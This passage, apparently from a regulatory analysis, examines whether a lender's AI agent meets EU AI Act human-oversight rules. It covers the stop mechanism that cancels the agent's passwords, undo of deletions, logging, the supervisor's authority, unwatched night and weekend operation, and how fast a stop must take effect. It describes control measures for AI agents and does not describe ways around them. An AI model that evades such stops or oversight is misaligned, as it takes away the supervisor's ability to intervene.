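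If the agent is high-risk, the lender's design would meet several of the requirements. The stop cancels the agent's passwords, and it can leave the database in a safe state if the agent groups its changes into transactions. The supervisor can reverse deletions and override drafts. The lender already keeps logs, although it must store them for six months. The supervisor also has the authority to stop the agent without asking anyone, as Article 26 calls for, and the lender should be able to prove that she has it. IAPP says that companies often assume an organisational chart is enough. Dated drill results and training records would be better evidence.

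The lender's setup is harder to defend on nights and weekends, because the agent keeps running when nobody is watching and Article 14 requires that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The hold on emails and the undo period limit the damage, but neither provides a person who can intervene. The lender would be safer with someone on call, or with an agent that stops work at 5 PM.

Article 14 also sets no time limit for a stop to take effect. A lender whose stop takes 70 minutes could argue that it has the required button, while a regulator could reply that such slow oversight isn't effective. The amended Act provides for Commission guidelines on applying both articles, which could settle how quickly a stop must work.
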